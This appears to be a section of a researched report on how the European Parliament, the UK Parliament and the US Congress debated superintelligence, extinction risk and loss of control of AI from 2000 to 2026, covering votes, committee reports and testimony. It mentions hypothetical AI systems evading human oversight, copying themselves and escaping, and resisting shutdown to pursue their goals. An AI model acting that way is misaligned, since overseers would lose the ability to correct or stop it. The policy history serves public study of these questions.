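The committee finished its text in January 2017. The recital in Delvaux (2017), *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, reads only that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". This looks like a merger of two amendments, with the time frame from Delvaux and the cut from Voss. The full Parliament kept the sentence unchanged as recital P of its resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), adopted on 16 February. Parltrack, a website that republishes the Parliament's data, lists roll-call votes on nine of the report's recitals, but not on this one.

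The amendments include no reasons, but Kallas, who later became Estonia's prime minister and then the EU's foreign policy chief, gave one in the plenary debate the day before the vote. She said that books and films were good for starting emotional discussions but a bad basis for decisions, and that anyone who thought about robots "in terms of Star Wars and Terminator" would get them wrong. Her fellow liberal Dita Charanzová said legislators should keep their vision "closer to the ground". Both speeches are in the transcript, the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok* (2017), which has a Hungarian title but prints each speech in its original language.

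Charanzová's main example of science fiction was another of Delvaux's proposals, which asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that a robot could itself be liable for damage, perhaps through a compensation fund. Arne Gericke, a German conservative, compared the report to a cheap novel and objected most to electronic personhood. A study for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had also warned against "fanciful visions about robots" in the liability debate. The text therefore already had a reputation for fantasy when members attacked the survival recital. Electronic personhood nevertheless remained as an option for the Commission to explore "in the long run".

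### What stayed in, and what replaced it

The Parliament cut more than the alarming passages from Delvaux's 2016 draft. The final resolution also dropped her sentence that robotics offered "potential for virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term, and a clause about what would happen if robots ever became self-aware. Therese Comodini Cachia and Michał Boni, both from the center-right, had proposed removing that clause.

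The final text also dropped a draft recital about the ordinary risks of faulty code and the hacking of connected cars, drones and care robots. Schaake and van Miltenburg proposed the wording that replaced it, which says that developers should build in security and ethics from the start and accept legal liability for their products.

Max Andersson, a Swedish Green, had the most success in amending this part of the draft. He proposed a new recital, directly after the one on human survival, calling for "safeguards and the possibility of human control and verification" when companies, courts and public authorities make decisions with the help of algorithms. The resolution includes it word for word. Another new recital mentions the challenge of ensuring non-discrimination, due process and transparency when organizations use machine learning. The final recitals no longer mention the danger of humanity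 losing control of AI, but they cover more fully the concern that people will lose control of decisions that affect them.

In the one case before ChatGPT where the Parliament dealt with both extinction and rights, it clearly favored the rights language, which counts against the view that extinction talk crowds out rights. But in 2016 the extinction language had few defenders and no campaign behind it, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when it has more defenders and a campaign.

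The resolution dropped the draft's warning but added two statements, one on human control and one on long-term research. In paragraph 3, members considered it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Taken literally, this goes further than the warning, which only called for preparation. In paragraph 7, they called for research into the "possible long-term risks and opportunities" of robotics and AI, whereas Delvaux's draft had called for research programs that included a way to check results in the short term.

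The Parliament had therefore removed its explanation of why humans might lose control and added a demand that they never should. Nothing in the drafts shows that members meant the demand to replace the explanation. Paragraph 3 also discusses children and elderly people becoming emotionally attached to robots, which suggests that its drafters were thinking more about household and care robots than about superintelligence.

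### What members said about superhuman AI in 2017

In the February 2017 debate, two members took up the idea that machines might surpass human intelligence. Laura Ferrara, of Italy's Five Star Movement, said this possibility forced legislators to reflect on ethics, then moved on to bionic implants, military drones and whether a driverless car should protect its passenger or a group of pedestrians. Gilles Lebreton, who spoke for the far-right group that included France's National Front, was more definite than Delvaux's draft. Lebreton said robots would exceed human intellectual capacities in the near future, and that lawmakers should therefore set ethical principles on privacy and human freedom.

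Neither concluded, as Delvaux had in 2016, that control and survival might be at stake. Lebreton objected to electronic personhood, which he thought would free manufacturers from responsibility and please powerful lobbies.

Delvaux did not defend the lost warning either. She told members that robots were not science fiction and that the report was not hostile to technology, and spent much of her speech on jobs and the case for at least debating a universal income. Virginie Rozière, a French Socialist, backed Delvaux by quoting Elon Musk on employment, not extinction. Two days earlier, Musk had said that robots would do more and more tasks better than people, and that some kind of universal income would become necessary. Six years later he signed the letter asking laboratories to pause.

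Carlos Moedas, speaking for the Commission, listed the EU laws that already applied to robots and promised to look at liability. He also assured members that robots would free workers for creative and social activities where machines "cannot and will never replace us". The resolution that members passed the next day was less categorical and included a recital on AI surpassing human intellectual capacity.

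### Two counts of the final vote

The Parliament has published two different results for the vote of 16 February 2017. The summary in its legislative database, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. The press release issued that afternoon (European Parliament, 2017) gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions.

Other sources repeat both counts, but they may not be independent. Parltrack gives the first count in the same words as the database. Insurance Journal (2017) and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* give the second, and both may have taken it from the press office. The first count totals 609 voters and the second 604, so moving some members from "for" to "abstain" would not reconcile them. Somebody may have copied the result of another roll call on the same report, since there were many that day. The 396 figure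 is slightly better supported because the press office published it within hours and a specialist news agency printed it.

Whether 85 or 20 members abstained matters little for the history of the recital. About 76% of those who voted for or against were in favor, and they were voting on the whole resolution. The abstentions would matter more in a study of how far the robotics report divided the Parliament, because 85 would be a sign of much more unease than 20.

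Delvaux was unhappy with the result. Members had voted out the passages on basic income and on taxing robots' work, and she said they had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market", according to Insurance Journal. Agence Europe quoted her blaming a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate". Her public regrets were about jobs, and no one seems to have regretted the removal of the mention of human survival from recital I.

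The resolution required the Commission only to explain itself if it chose not to follow the recommendations. Its operative requests were about liability. The sentence on superhuman AI was a recital in a non-binding text, so it had almost no legal weight.

### From dismissal to the pause letter

The Parliament was more sceptical when it returned to the subject five years later. In 2020 it had set up a temporary special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age. The rapporteur was Axel Voss, who had proposed cutting the references to human control and survival from the robotics draft. The full Parliament adopted the committee's report in May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions.

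Unlike the robotics resolution, the 2022 text named general AI and artificial superintelligence. It called them hypothetical concepts behind many people's fears, and said it was doubtful that such systems could be achieved with existing technology and under known scientific laws. It said legislators should instead deal with harm that AI was already doing, such as racial and sex discrimination. This was a step back from 2017, when the Parliament accepted that superhuman AI was possible in the long term.

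ChatGPT came out six months after that vote. The special committee's chair, the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache, was by then one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the AI Act. In April 2023 he and eleven other members answered the pause letter, accepting its core message and promising rules for foundation models. They called some of its statements alarmist but did not list them, so it is impossible to tell whether they meant the loss of control of civilization, the six-month moratorium or something else.

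In the robotics text, members had left out the prospect of humanity losing control and asked that people keep control of machines. Members handled control similarly in 2023, but they were then negotiating a binding law, so their request that laboratories keep control of their own systems could become a legal duty.

The risk of extinction from AI came up again in the Parliament that September, when von der Leyen read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence about it in her State of the Union address, the Commission president's yearly speech to the Parliament. She presented it as the warning of hundreds of experts, academics and technology executives, and told members not to underestimate "very real threats". Her proposals were moderate. She wanted the Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act quickly, companies to make voluntary commitments before it applied, and an international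 panel of scientists to advise governments on AI, as one already does on climate change.

Von der Leyen's warning had no legal force, but it was stronger than anything in the 2016 draft because it dropped the "perhaps" with which Delvaux had qualified the threat to human survival. She was also quoting someone else, which let her raise extinction without committing the Commission to a view of how likely it was. The members who signed the April letter had done roughly the opposite, promising to legislate while keeping their distance from the alarm.

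### The debates of 2026

By 2026 campaigners were raising the question with members directly, as PauseAI's chief executive did at the group's event in February. In May the Parliament turned its attention to Anthropic's Mythos model. A letter in June called for a standing committee on AI, which, unlike the special committee of 2020 to 2022, would be permanent.

Members debated AI in plenary on 22 October and adopted a resolution on 12 November, by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The resolution takes up the idea of an international agreement. In 2016, Delvaux had thought of amending two international conventions on road traffic and traffic accidents, because driverless cars were then the machines that most urgently needed international rules.

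About 75% of those who voted for or against the November resolution supported it, almost the same share as in 2017. The 2022 report, which had called superintelligence hypothetical, won 94%. Differently composed parliaments were voting on long texts, so the figures don't measure opinion on superintelligence alone. They suggest that members agreed more easily when the subject was discrimination and Europe's competitiveness.

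## The UK Parliament, 2018 to 2026

A committee of the House of Lords, the UK's unelected upper chamber, took much the same view of superintelligence as the European Parliament, which called it hypothetical four years later. In early 2026, peers questioned ministers about superintelligence four times in under four weeks. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had chaired the committee, was by then among those who wanted to prohibit it.

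### The 2018 committee

The House of Lords set up its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017. In its 2018 report, *AI in the UK*, the committee wrote that it had discussed "superintelligent machines which far surpass our own cognitive abilities", but thought the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing": prejudice built into automated decisions, a few companies' control of data, and job losses.

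Members also ruled the subject out by definition, saying that "artificial intelligence" in their report would normally mean narrow AI, systems that perform specific tasks, and not AGI. They justified this by saying there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI. They cited only a submission from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge as evidence, though many specialists would have agreed at the time.

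The committee also reported an early version of the distraction argument. Witnesses connected with AI development complained that films and newspapers drew attention away from immediate threats and toward remote ones such as superintelligence. They feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Unlike the executives Kayser-Bril describes, these witnesses wanted the public to be less afraid. Even if talk of remote threats later became useful to companies, that was not obvious in 2018.

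Members recommended five ethical principles and a global summit on norms, and advised against AI-specific law for now. Within days the Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, objected that they had left out superintelligence, and sarcastically asked what sort of fantasist would fear such machines.

### The Lords debates of 2023

Parliament returned to the subject after the open letters of spring 2023. On 26 June Lord Harries of Pentregarth, a retired bishop, asked what the government was doing to reach a global agreement on advanced AI. Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister for AI, pointed to a summit planned for the autumn, according to Hansard (2023). The Archbishop of York welcomed the question, and Church in Parliament's *Archbishop of York asks about role of civil societies in regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes him telling peers that "what is best in us is beyond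 rationality", since laying down one's life for one's friends is not a rational decision.

A full debate followed on 24 July, on a motion that the House "takes note" of advanced AI and its risks, which did not commit the House to any position. Lord Ravensdale, an engineer and crossbencher (a peer without a party), opened it. He defined superintelligence as something that "far exceeds human intellectual capabilities in every area" and compared its possible arrival to Cortés's sails appearing off the Aztec coast in 1519. He took his main argument (Hansard, 2023) from the economist Martin Weitzman, who justified spending on climate change by the small chance of a very bad outcome. Ravensdale wanted the government to apply the same reasoning to superintelligence, and proposed setting up a new research body and giving legal force to the government's five AI principles.

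Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, spoke only about extinction. He asked peers whether they would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5% chance of crashing. The Labour peer Lord Watson of Wyre Forest called the singularity, the point at which technological advance becomes uncontrollable, "no longer hypothetical but inevitable".

Others were unpersuaded. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the Conservative chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, warned against "scaremongering about the future" and said it suited "the big tech bros" that so few people understood what was going on. Lord St John of Bletso, who had sat on the 2018 committee, had heard on a podcast that half of leading AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction. He was not alarmed, because general AI remained theoretical, and he thought a moratorium was impossible.

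Lord Rees of Ludlow, the astronomer, took a position between the two. He said that the headlines about extinction might be scaremongering, but that misuse or malfunction of AI could still harm society on the scale of a pandemic. He worried less about a takeover than about dependence on networks whose failure could spread from the power grid to the internet and across borders, a danger that does not require machines more intelligent than people.

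Much of the debate was about other things. Baroness Primarolo, a Labour peer, described Amazon warehouse staff in Coventry who had to meet targets they could never know, and Royal Mail workers who felt their handheld devices were tracking them. The Earl of Devon asked about copyright, Viscount Colville of Culross about journalism and Lord Kakkar about biased medical data. Lord Browne of Ladyton, who in 2026 would argue for a ban on superintelligence, called AI "a potentially existential risk" but spent most of his speech on coordination in Whitehall and public trust in military AI.

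Two speakers drew on bioethics. Primarolo recalled how scientists and the public had settled the ethics of embryology forty years earlier. That effort led to a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Harries, a former member, wanted the government's new AI taskforce to copy the authority's panel of scientists, who watch for developments and report them to an ethics committee. Both speakers were talking about AI in general. Peers first applied the model to superintelligence in 2026.

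Camrose replied that some risks were hard to measure, "such as the possibility of super-intelligence putting humanity in danger". He said the government needed to consider these risks carefully and address them "where appropriate". He also said that new central functions in government would monitor AI risks, including existential ones.

### Committee reports and the Bletchley summit

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened its inquiry into AI on 20 October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), came out on 31 August 2023 and set out twelve challenges for governments. One was an "existential challenge", a phrase Cozier (2023) used in the headline *UK Committee calls for international cooperation to address existential challenge of AI*. The MPs were less alarmed than that headline. The IPKat's *UK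 Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Report on AI* (2023) quotes them warning against viewing AI as "a form of magic" or as something that creates sentient, self-improving machines. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair, spoke of risks to "long-established and cherished rights" that ranged from privacy to national security, according to Advanced Television's *MPs identify 12 AI governance challenges*.

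On 1 and 2 November 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries signed a declaration, and the government launched an AI Safety Institute to test new models before and after release. The 2018 committee had asked for a global gathering of this kind, but had largely set aside the risks the summit addressed. The government used the term AGI cautiously in a discussion paper it had issued the week before, noting that debate had intensified over "whether or when" anyone might achieve AGI, but arguing that a model's risks "derive from its capabilities".

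In *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, Stowell's House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote that ministers had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The committee had heard 41 expert witnesses, and its specialist adviser was Wooldridge, whose evidence the 2018 committee had relied on. According to a UK Parliament transcript, the chair opened one session by asking a scientist from the AI company Cohere whether language models presented a limited or an existential risk.

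The members separated catastrophic risk from existential risk, which few speakers in either House had done. They defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage. They thought one was unlikely within three years but could not rule it out, and they called the lack of agreed warning signs an "intelligence blind spot". They wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models because relying on a few firms' voluntary commitments "would be naïve". They considered fears of existential risk "exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities", which included cyber attacks, child sexual abuse material, discrimination and copyright.

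This is the clearest endorsement of the distraction argument in the UK record, and it came from a committee that also warned of companies capturing their regulators. But the committee asked for binding tests of the most powerful models, much as campaigners worried about human extinction do. So although the two groups disagreed about extinction, they were closer on what to do next than that disagreement suggested.

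The Commons committee finished its inquiry on 28 May 2024, during a general election campaign. Lewis Silkin's *Governing the ungovernable* (2024) reports that MPs revisited their twelve challenges and addressed their advice to "whoever is in Government after the General Election". Labour, which had promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, won the election.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, has since considered superintelligence and human rights in the same session. It questioned Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that people could not control a superintelligence, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in the workplace, about how AI might affect human rights.

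### 8 January 2026: the MI5 warning

Fairfax secured the first debate of 2026. He asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable", given a warning from Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, about "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight" (Hansard, 2026). A security chief was a useful source for Fairfax, because most of the earlier warnings had come from campaigners and companies. But the words he quoted concern loss of control, and Fairfax linked them to extinction by citing the Center for AI Safety's statement immediately afterwards.

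He asked ministers to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in the UK and to champion an international prohibition. He thought they had perhaps five years. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, feared they might have less, and said superintelligence worried her even more than what chatbots do to children. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, a Conservative, suggested how a prohibition might work. He said the most advanced systems need chips that only a scarce supply of machines can make, so governments could monitor who gets them. They could also require data centres to have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

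Two peers were more concerned about other dangers. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, worried about dependence on American companies and cited that week's £240 million defence contract with the US firm Palantir. She said AI would evade human control because people had designed systems "in which no one is responsible". Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green, doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence. She cited a power cut in Berlin that had hit 45,000 households as evidence that the systems any AI depends on are fragile. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, who supported Fairfax, also raised talking teddy bears and young people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots.

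Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, proposed the Warnock model. From 1982 to 1984 the philosopher Mary Warnock led an inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology, which recommended a limit of 14 days for research on embryos at a time when scientists could keep them alive for only about two days. Harding argued that Warnock had settled the ethical questions before the technology advanced, whereas the institute that tests AI models examines only what they can do. She wanted philosophers and social scientists to do the same for AGI as Warnock had done. Two years earlier, Harding had sat on the committee that called existential concerns exaggerated. Now she spoke of "very real fears" that the technology could get out of control.

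The comparison is attractive but has two problems. Nobody has agreed on a measure of superintelligence, whereas anyone can count 14 days. Warnock's rule also governed laboratories under British law, while most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. Harding could reply that other countries later treated Warnock's report as a standard without being required to.

Replying for the Labour government, Lord Leong said that McCallum's warning "focused on responsibility" and had nothing to do with panic or science fiction. He said some experts thought AGI was possible by 2030, but the government could not be sure. The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and would distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping such systems under control. He said existing regulators should regulate most AI "at the point of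 use".

Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave "a free pass" to the companies that develop general AI. Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate and that he personally thought one AI bill could hardly cover everything. He did not respond to Fairfax's three requests or to Harding's proposal.

### 26 and 29 January 2026: regulation and a moratorium

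On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, first said that the definition and feasibility of superintelligence were disputed, then that the government would "remain vigilant" and that the AI Security Institute's findings would inform existing regulators. When Clement-Jones asked why there was no consultation or draft bill 18 months after the election, she said she would not speculate about future legislation.

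Harding put the Warnock idea to her. According to Hansard, Lloyd answered that the institute already looked at "the science and the implications of AI" with other research bodies, and that this was "bearing great fruit". In effect, she declined the proposal. The idea was older than the campaign against superintelligence, since a Commons committee had recommended a standing commission on AI in October 2016.

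Three days later Hunt had a longer debate on whether the government would propose an international moratorium. He thanked ControlAI for its support and said he was "no Luddite". He argued that each company speeds up because its rivals do, and that the worst case was the one the AI Security Institute had described in December, a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". He said that even hostile states share an interest in avoiding that outcome.

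Ten peers, including Hunt, spoke besides the minister, and they divided evenly. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium and binding rules "our only hope". Foster, Clement-Jones and the Bishop of Hereford also supported prohibition. The other five doubted or opposed a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president, and wanted companies to report on and audit their use of AI in the meantime. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, thought it unenforceable, and Lord Patel, also a crossbencher, said it would not work. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, from Hunt's party, asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

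Both sides drew comparisons with arms control. In Hansard (2026), Hunt cited a 1980s nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which over 98% of countries have ratified. The first was presumably the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States left in 2019. Clement-Jones preferred the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and told peers that every country had signed it within two years. This was wrong. The protocol took effect in 1989, but ratification became universal only in 2009.

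Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, drew the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons. Building them takes enriched uranium and vast plants that others can see, he argued, and North Korea still managed it. Superintelligence would be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda build it first. He preferred to spend heavily on checking models and to offer any working "kill switch" to the whole world. Hunt had asked for an international agreement, so Markham's objection to a one-sided moratorium only partly applied to his proposal. Markham's point about hiding is stronger, but it depends on how much computing power superintelligence will need. If Goldsmith was right about scarce chips and huge data centres, a terrorist group could not build it unnoticed.

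In the theological speech, the Bishop of Hereford distinguished intelligence from wisdom and from love, which Thomas Aquinas defined as willing the good of another. He said love leads people in the Lords to different conclusions about assisted dying, and he could not see how an algorithm would capture that. He thought a moratorium was "the only safe way forward" until people can build such virtues into machines and shut the machines down safely. His argument is about a machine's character more than its capability, so it would also apply to a machine no more intelligent than a person if it could set its own goals.

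Tarassenko's proposals were the most detailed. He used a Google DeepMind scale on which AI at the first level matches an unskilled person and AI at the fifth outperforms everyone. On that scale AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, was already superhuman at one task, but general AI was still at the first level. He expected the next generation of models to reach the second level. He wanted ministers to consult on regulating those models, giving the AI Security Institute a legal basis, and requiring companies to open their models to its tests, which are currently voluntary.

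Lloyd's reply summarised the work of existing regulators, the institute and international bodies. She said AI must remain "secure and controllable", that the government was "unable to speculate on any further legislation", and that being competitive in AI was "the way that will keep us safest of all". She used neither "moratorium" nor "superintelligence". Her answer to Hunt was in effect no, though she did not say so directly, and it was close to Markham's view that Britain is safer if it stays in the AI race.

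### 3 February 2026: when superintelligence might arrive

Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked when the government expected superintelligence and how it would affect the UK. Leong answered that there was considerable debate, but some experts believed AI "could exceed human capabilities by 2030", with significant effects on the economy and national security. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected within "the next couple of years", although he had not said this. She then asked for independent testing of models before and after release, and Leong promised legislation "where necessary".

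Tarassenko raised the International AI Safety Report, published that day with guidance from 100 experts, which found that AI was improving faster than expected. He again asked for a commission. Leong replied that the AI Security Institute tested models "against clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception" (Hansard, 2026). Leong used "red lines" to mean test criteria, while campaigners use it for things they want governments to prohibit. Clement-Jones had signed an international call for red lines in the campaigners' sense. Companies submit their models voluntarily, so the tests alone create no legal consequence for a model that crosses a line.

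The other questions were mostly economic. Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative who expected AGI in the 2040s if ever, asked how small British firms could win government contracts. Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, a Labour peer, asked about jobs, and Leong said that however advanced the machines became, "they are not yet standing at this Dispatch Box". Colville asked whether Britain might follow California and make developers publish assessments of catastrophic risk. Leong did not answer and talked instead about skills and small businesses.

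### The House of Commons

The closest Commons equivalent came earlier, on 10 December 2025, when Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened a debate on AI safety. He thanked two people from PauseAI for helping to prepare it. Westminster Brief's *AI safety* reproduces his speech, which he divided into "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world". The bad included scams, data centres' energy use and up to 8 million British jobs at risk. On the potential end of the world, he quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and said that a sandwich faced more regulation than AI companies. He asked for an AI bill and a select committee on AI.

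Other MPs focused on more immediate problems. One described chatbots that gave people with eating disorders advice on losing more weight, and another raised the risk that AI would mistranslate British Sign Language. A third, a solicitor, said image generators drew female solicitors barely clothed in front of a library of books. She also thought that "any sensible-thinking person", not just "a catastrophist", would worry about putting poorly understood models into military hardware. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said the secretary of state had promised her committee to legislate where needed, but had not committed to an AI bill.

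In both Houses, members raised extinction and present harms together, often in the same speech, and campaign groups helped them prepare. Neither House voted. Peers repeatedly asked narrow questions about superintelligence, which ministers had to address, whereas MPs could range more widely under the heading of "AI safety". Scientists and bishops in the Lords supplied most of the technical detail and all the theological arguments. At committee level, however, the Lords was more sceptical, calling concerns about existential risk exaggerated in a 2024 report, whereas a Commons committee had listed the existential challenge among twelve AI challenges in 2023.

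### How ministers' wording changed

The table quotes ministers' statements on superhuman AI, including Lloyd's December 2025 written answer to the Conservative peer Lord Robathan, published by UK Parliament.

| Date | Minister | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2023 | Camrose (Conservative) | "the possibility of super-intelligence putting humanity in danger" |
| 17 December 2025 | Lloyd (Labour) | the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously" |
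| 8 January 2026 | Leong (Labour) | some experts believe AGI "could be reached by 2030" |
| 26 January 2026 | Lloyd | there is debate about "whether it is achievable" |
| 29 January 2026 | Lloyd | AI capabilities that would contribute to "AI's ability to evade human control" |
| 3 February 2026 | Leong | AI "could exceed human capabilities by 2030" |

In 2026 the wording varied more by minister than by date. Lloyd stressed uncertainty and Leong repeated a forecast, although they spoke for the same department. The wording changed more between the two governments. Camrose told peers that the state would monitor "existential risks". Leong and Lloyd spoke of control and national security, and did not use "existential" or "extinction" in any of the four exchanges of 2026, even though Fairfax and Foster had asked them to formally acknowledge the risk of extinction.

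One plausible reason for ministers' reluctance to mention danger to humanity is that doing so had become politically riskier. In 2023, such a warning helped promote a summit. By 2026, ControlAI had tied it to a demand for binding rules, so a minister who accepted the warning would have found it harder to refuse the rules. The AI Safety Institute's change of name to the AI Security Institute fits this explanation, though it may also reflect a new government's wish to sound practical.

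Policy changed much less than the vocabulary did. Both governments relied on existing regulators and had a central body study the most advanced models. Camrose said in 2023 that ministers were "unafraid to take further steps if needed", and Lloyd said in 2026 that they were "prepared to step up to the challenges of AI". Neither minister told peers what would trigger further steps.

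## The US Congress, 2007 to 2026

Members of Congress heard about superhuman machines long before members of the European Parliament did, and for years mostly from Brad Sherman, a Democratic representative from Los Angeles. In a December 2007 speech to a healthcare technology conference, he called "engineered intelligence", by which he meant any computer or genetically engineered creature more intelligent than a person, more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. Sherman (2007), in *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*, cited experts who had told the House Science Committee in 2003 that a computer would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years. Intelligent computers would then help design more intelligent ones, the process I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion.

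Sherman did not assume that such a machine would be hostile. He said that his washing machine did not care whether he turned it off but his pet mouse did, so a machine might be brilliant and still have no wish to survive. He had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop computers without self-awareness, "or at least ambition". Bostrom's later argument about resistance to correction suggests that this would be hard, since a machine cannot pursue any goal once it is off.

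### Why nothing followed Sherman's warnings

Sherman had first raised the subject on the House floor in 2000. On 17 May he ranked engineered intelligence with nuclear proliferation, environmental catastrophe and overpopulation, and said he would introduce a bill for a national commission on it. He told the House that his staff had advised against the speech because he would be the only member talking about the subject and would "look weird" (Congressional Record, 2000). Three weeks later he proposed the commission again, saying that Washington has a tradition of creating a commission when it does not know what to do, and another of waiting until some development threatens jobs in members' own districts (Congressional Record, 2000).

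At a House Science Committee meeting, Sherman repeated the 25-year forecast and asked for more discussion and perhaps a report, but did not propose an amendment. His staff were right about the reception. *Brad Sherman*, a post on the political humor blog Wonkette, described this as protecting your family from "the robot menace".

Sherman also made the subject harder to act on by linking it to genetics. He thought engineered animals were more worrying in one respect, because anything made from DNA inherits a drive to survive. As a subcommittee chair in 2008, he held a hearing on human genetic modification and put his May 2000 speech in the appendix to the record, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008). The word "superintelligence" appeared in coverage of the hearing, but as a possible result of genetic research. The report by the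 Center for Genetics and Society (CGS), a campaign group, began with a list of such results, "Supersoldiers, superintelligence, superanimals, and supercomputers".

By April 2023 the rest of Congress was interested, and Sherman told the House that it had "squandered at least 23 years". In *Issues of the Day*, Sherman (2023) asked for 10% of all spending on AI research to go to monitoring AI systems for self-awareness, volition and ambition. He thought the six-month pause that Elon Musk and others had just requested would accomplish little. Although he had warned about AI for longer than any other member, he was now less hurried than many newcomers. He had pushed back his own forecast of the danger to the second half of the century, because he thought ChatGPT passed as human by copying the internet "like a parrot". He has since introduced a bill to fund the monitoring research, and told graduates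 in June 2026 that the pause "lasted six minutes" (Office of Congressman Brad Sherman, *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later*, 2026).

### The Senate hearing of November 2016

On 30 November 2016, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Hawking and Musk had warned publicly about superhuman AI by then. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told senators that the systems of the day were like idiot savants, each very good at one narrow problem, and that nobody knew how to build one that could reason broadly. Greg Brockman spoke for OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than a year old that hoped to build human-level AI safely. He and the other witnesses mainly wanted public money for basic research and ways to measure progress.

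Senators therefore left with no reason to legislate about machines surpassing people. The specialists had told them that this was a distant research question, much as Wooldridge would tell the House of Lords a year later. The congressional term also had only weeks left to run. Cruz, however, warned that ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia would endanger national security, and that concern shaped most of what Congress later said about superintelligence.

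### Altman, Bengio, Russell and Amodei before the Senate, 2023

On 16 May 2023, seven weeks after the pause letter, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then offered a milder reading, that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which he called his own nightmare.

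Altman accepted the invitation and talked about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. When pressed, Altman said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, but two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which named extinction as a risk from AI.

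Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who was the subcommittee's senior minority member, asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power to ordinary people, or like the atom bomb, a great breakthrough whose consequences still haunt everyone. He said he did not know, and that the answer depended partly on what Congress did. Altman told the subcommittee that AI could be "a printing press moment". People decide how to use both a press and a bomb, so the comparison left out the possibility that had brought superintelligence into the debate, a machine that acts on its own.

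John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to asking about extinction directly. He asked the witnesses to assume that "a berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, on purpose or by accident, to kill everyone, and to say what reforms they would make. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, safety standards with tests for whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits. Other senators asked about elections, local news and songwriters' royalties.

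The second hearing, on 25 July, had three witnesses who all took loss of control seriously. Blumenthal referred in his opening remarks to the danger of human extinction and said that the word he kept hearing about AI was "scary". Their answers differed in emphasis:

- Yoshua Bengio said that AI at human level, which he had once expected to take decades or even centuries, could arrive within a few years or a few decades. He wanted limits on who could use powerful systems, more research on making them follow human intentions, and work on defenses against any that went rogue.
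- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, asked how people could keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves. He wanted a licensing agency, and wanted regulators to take a system off the market if it broke into other computers or copied itself.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sorted the risks by time. He placed a threat to humanity from autonomous systems in the long term and spent most of his testimony on the medium term. Within two or three years, he said, AI might help many more people to carry out biological attacks.

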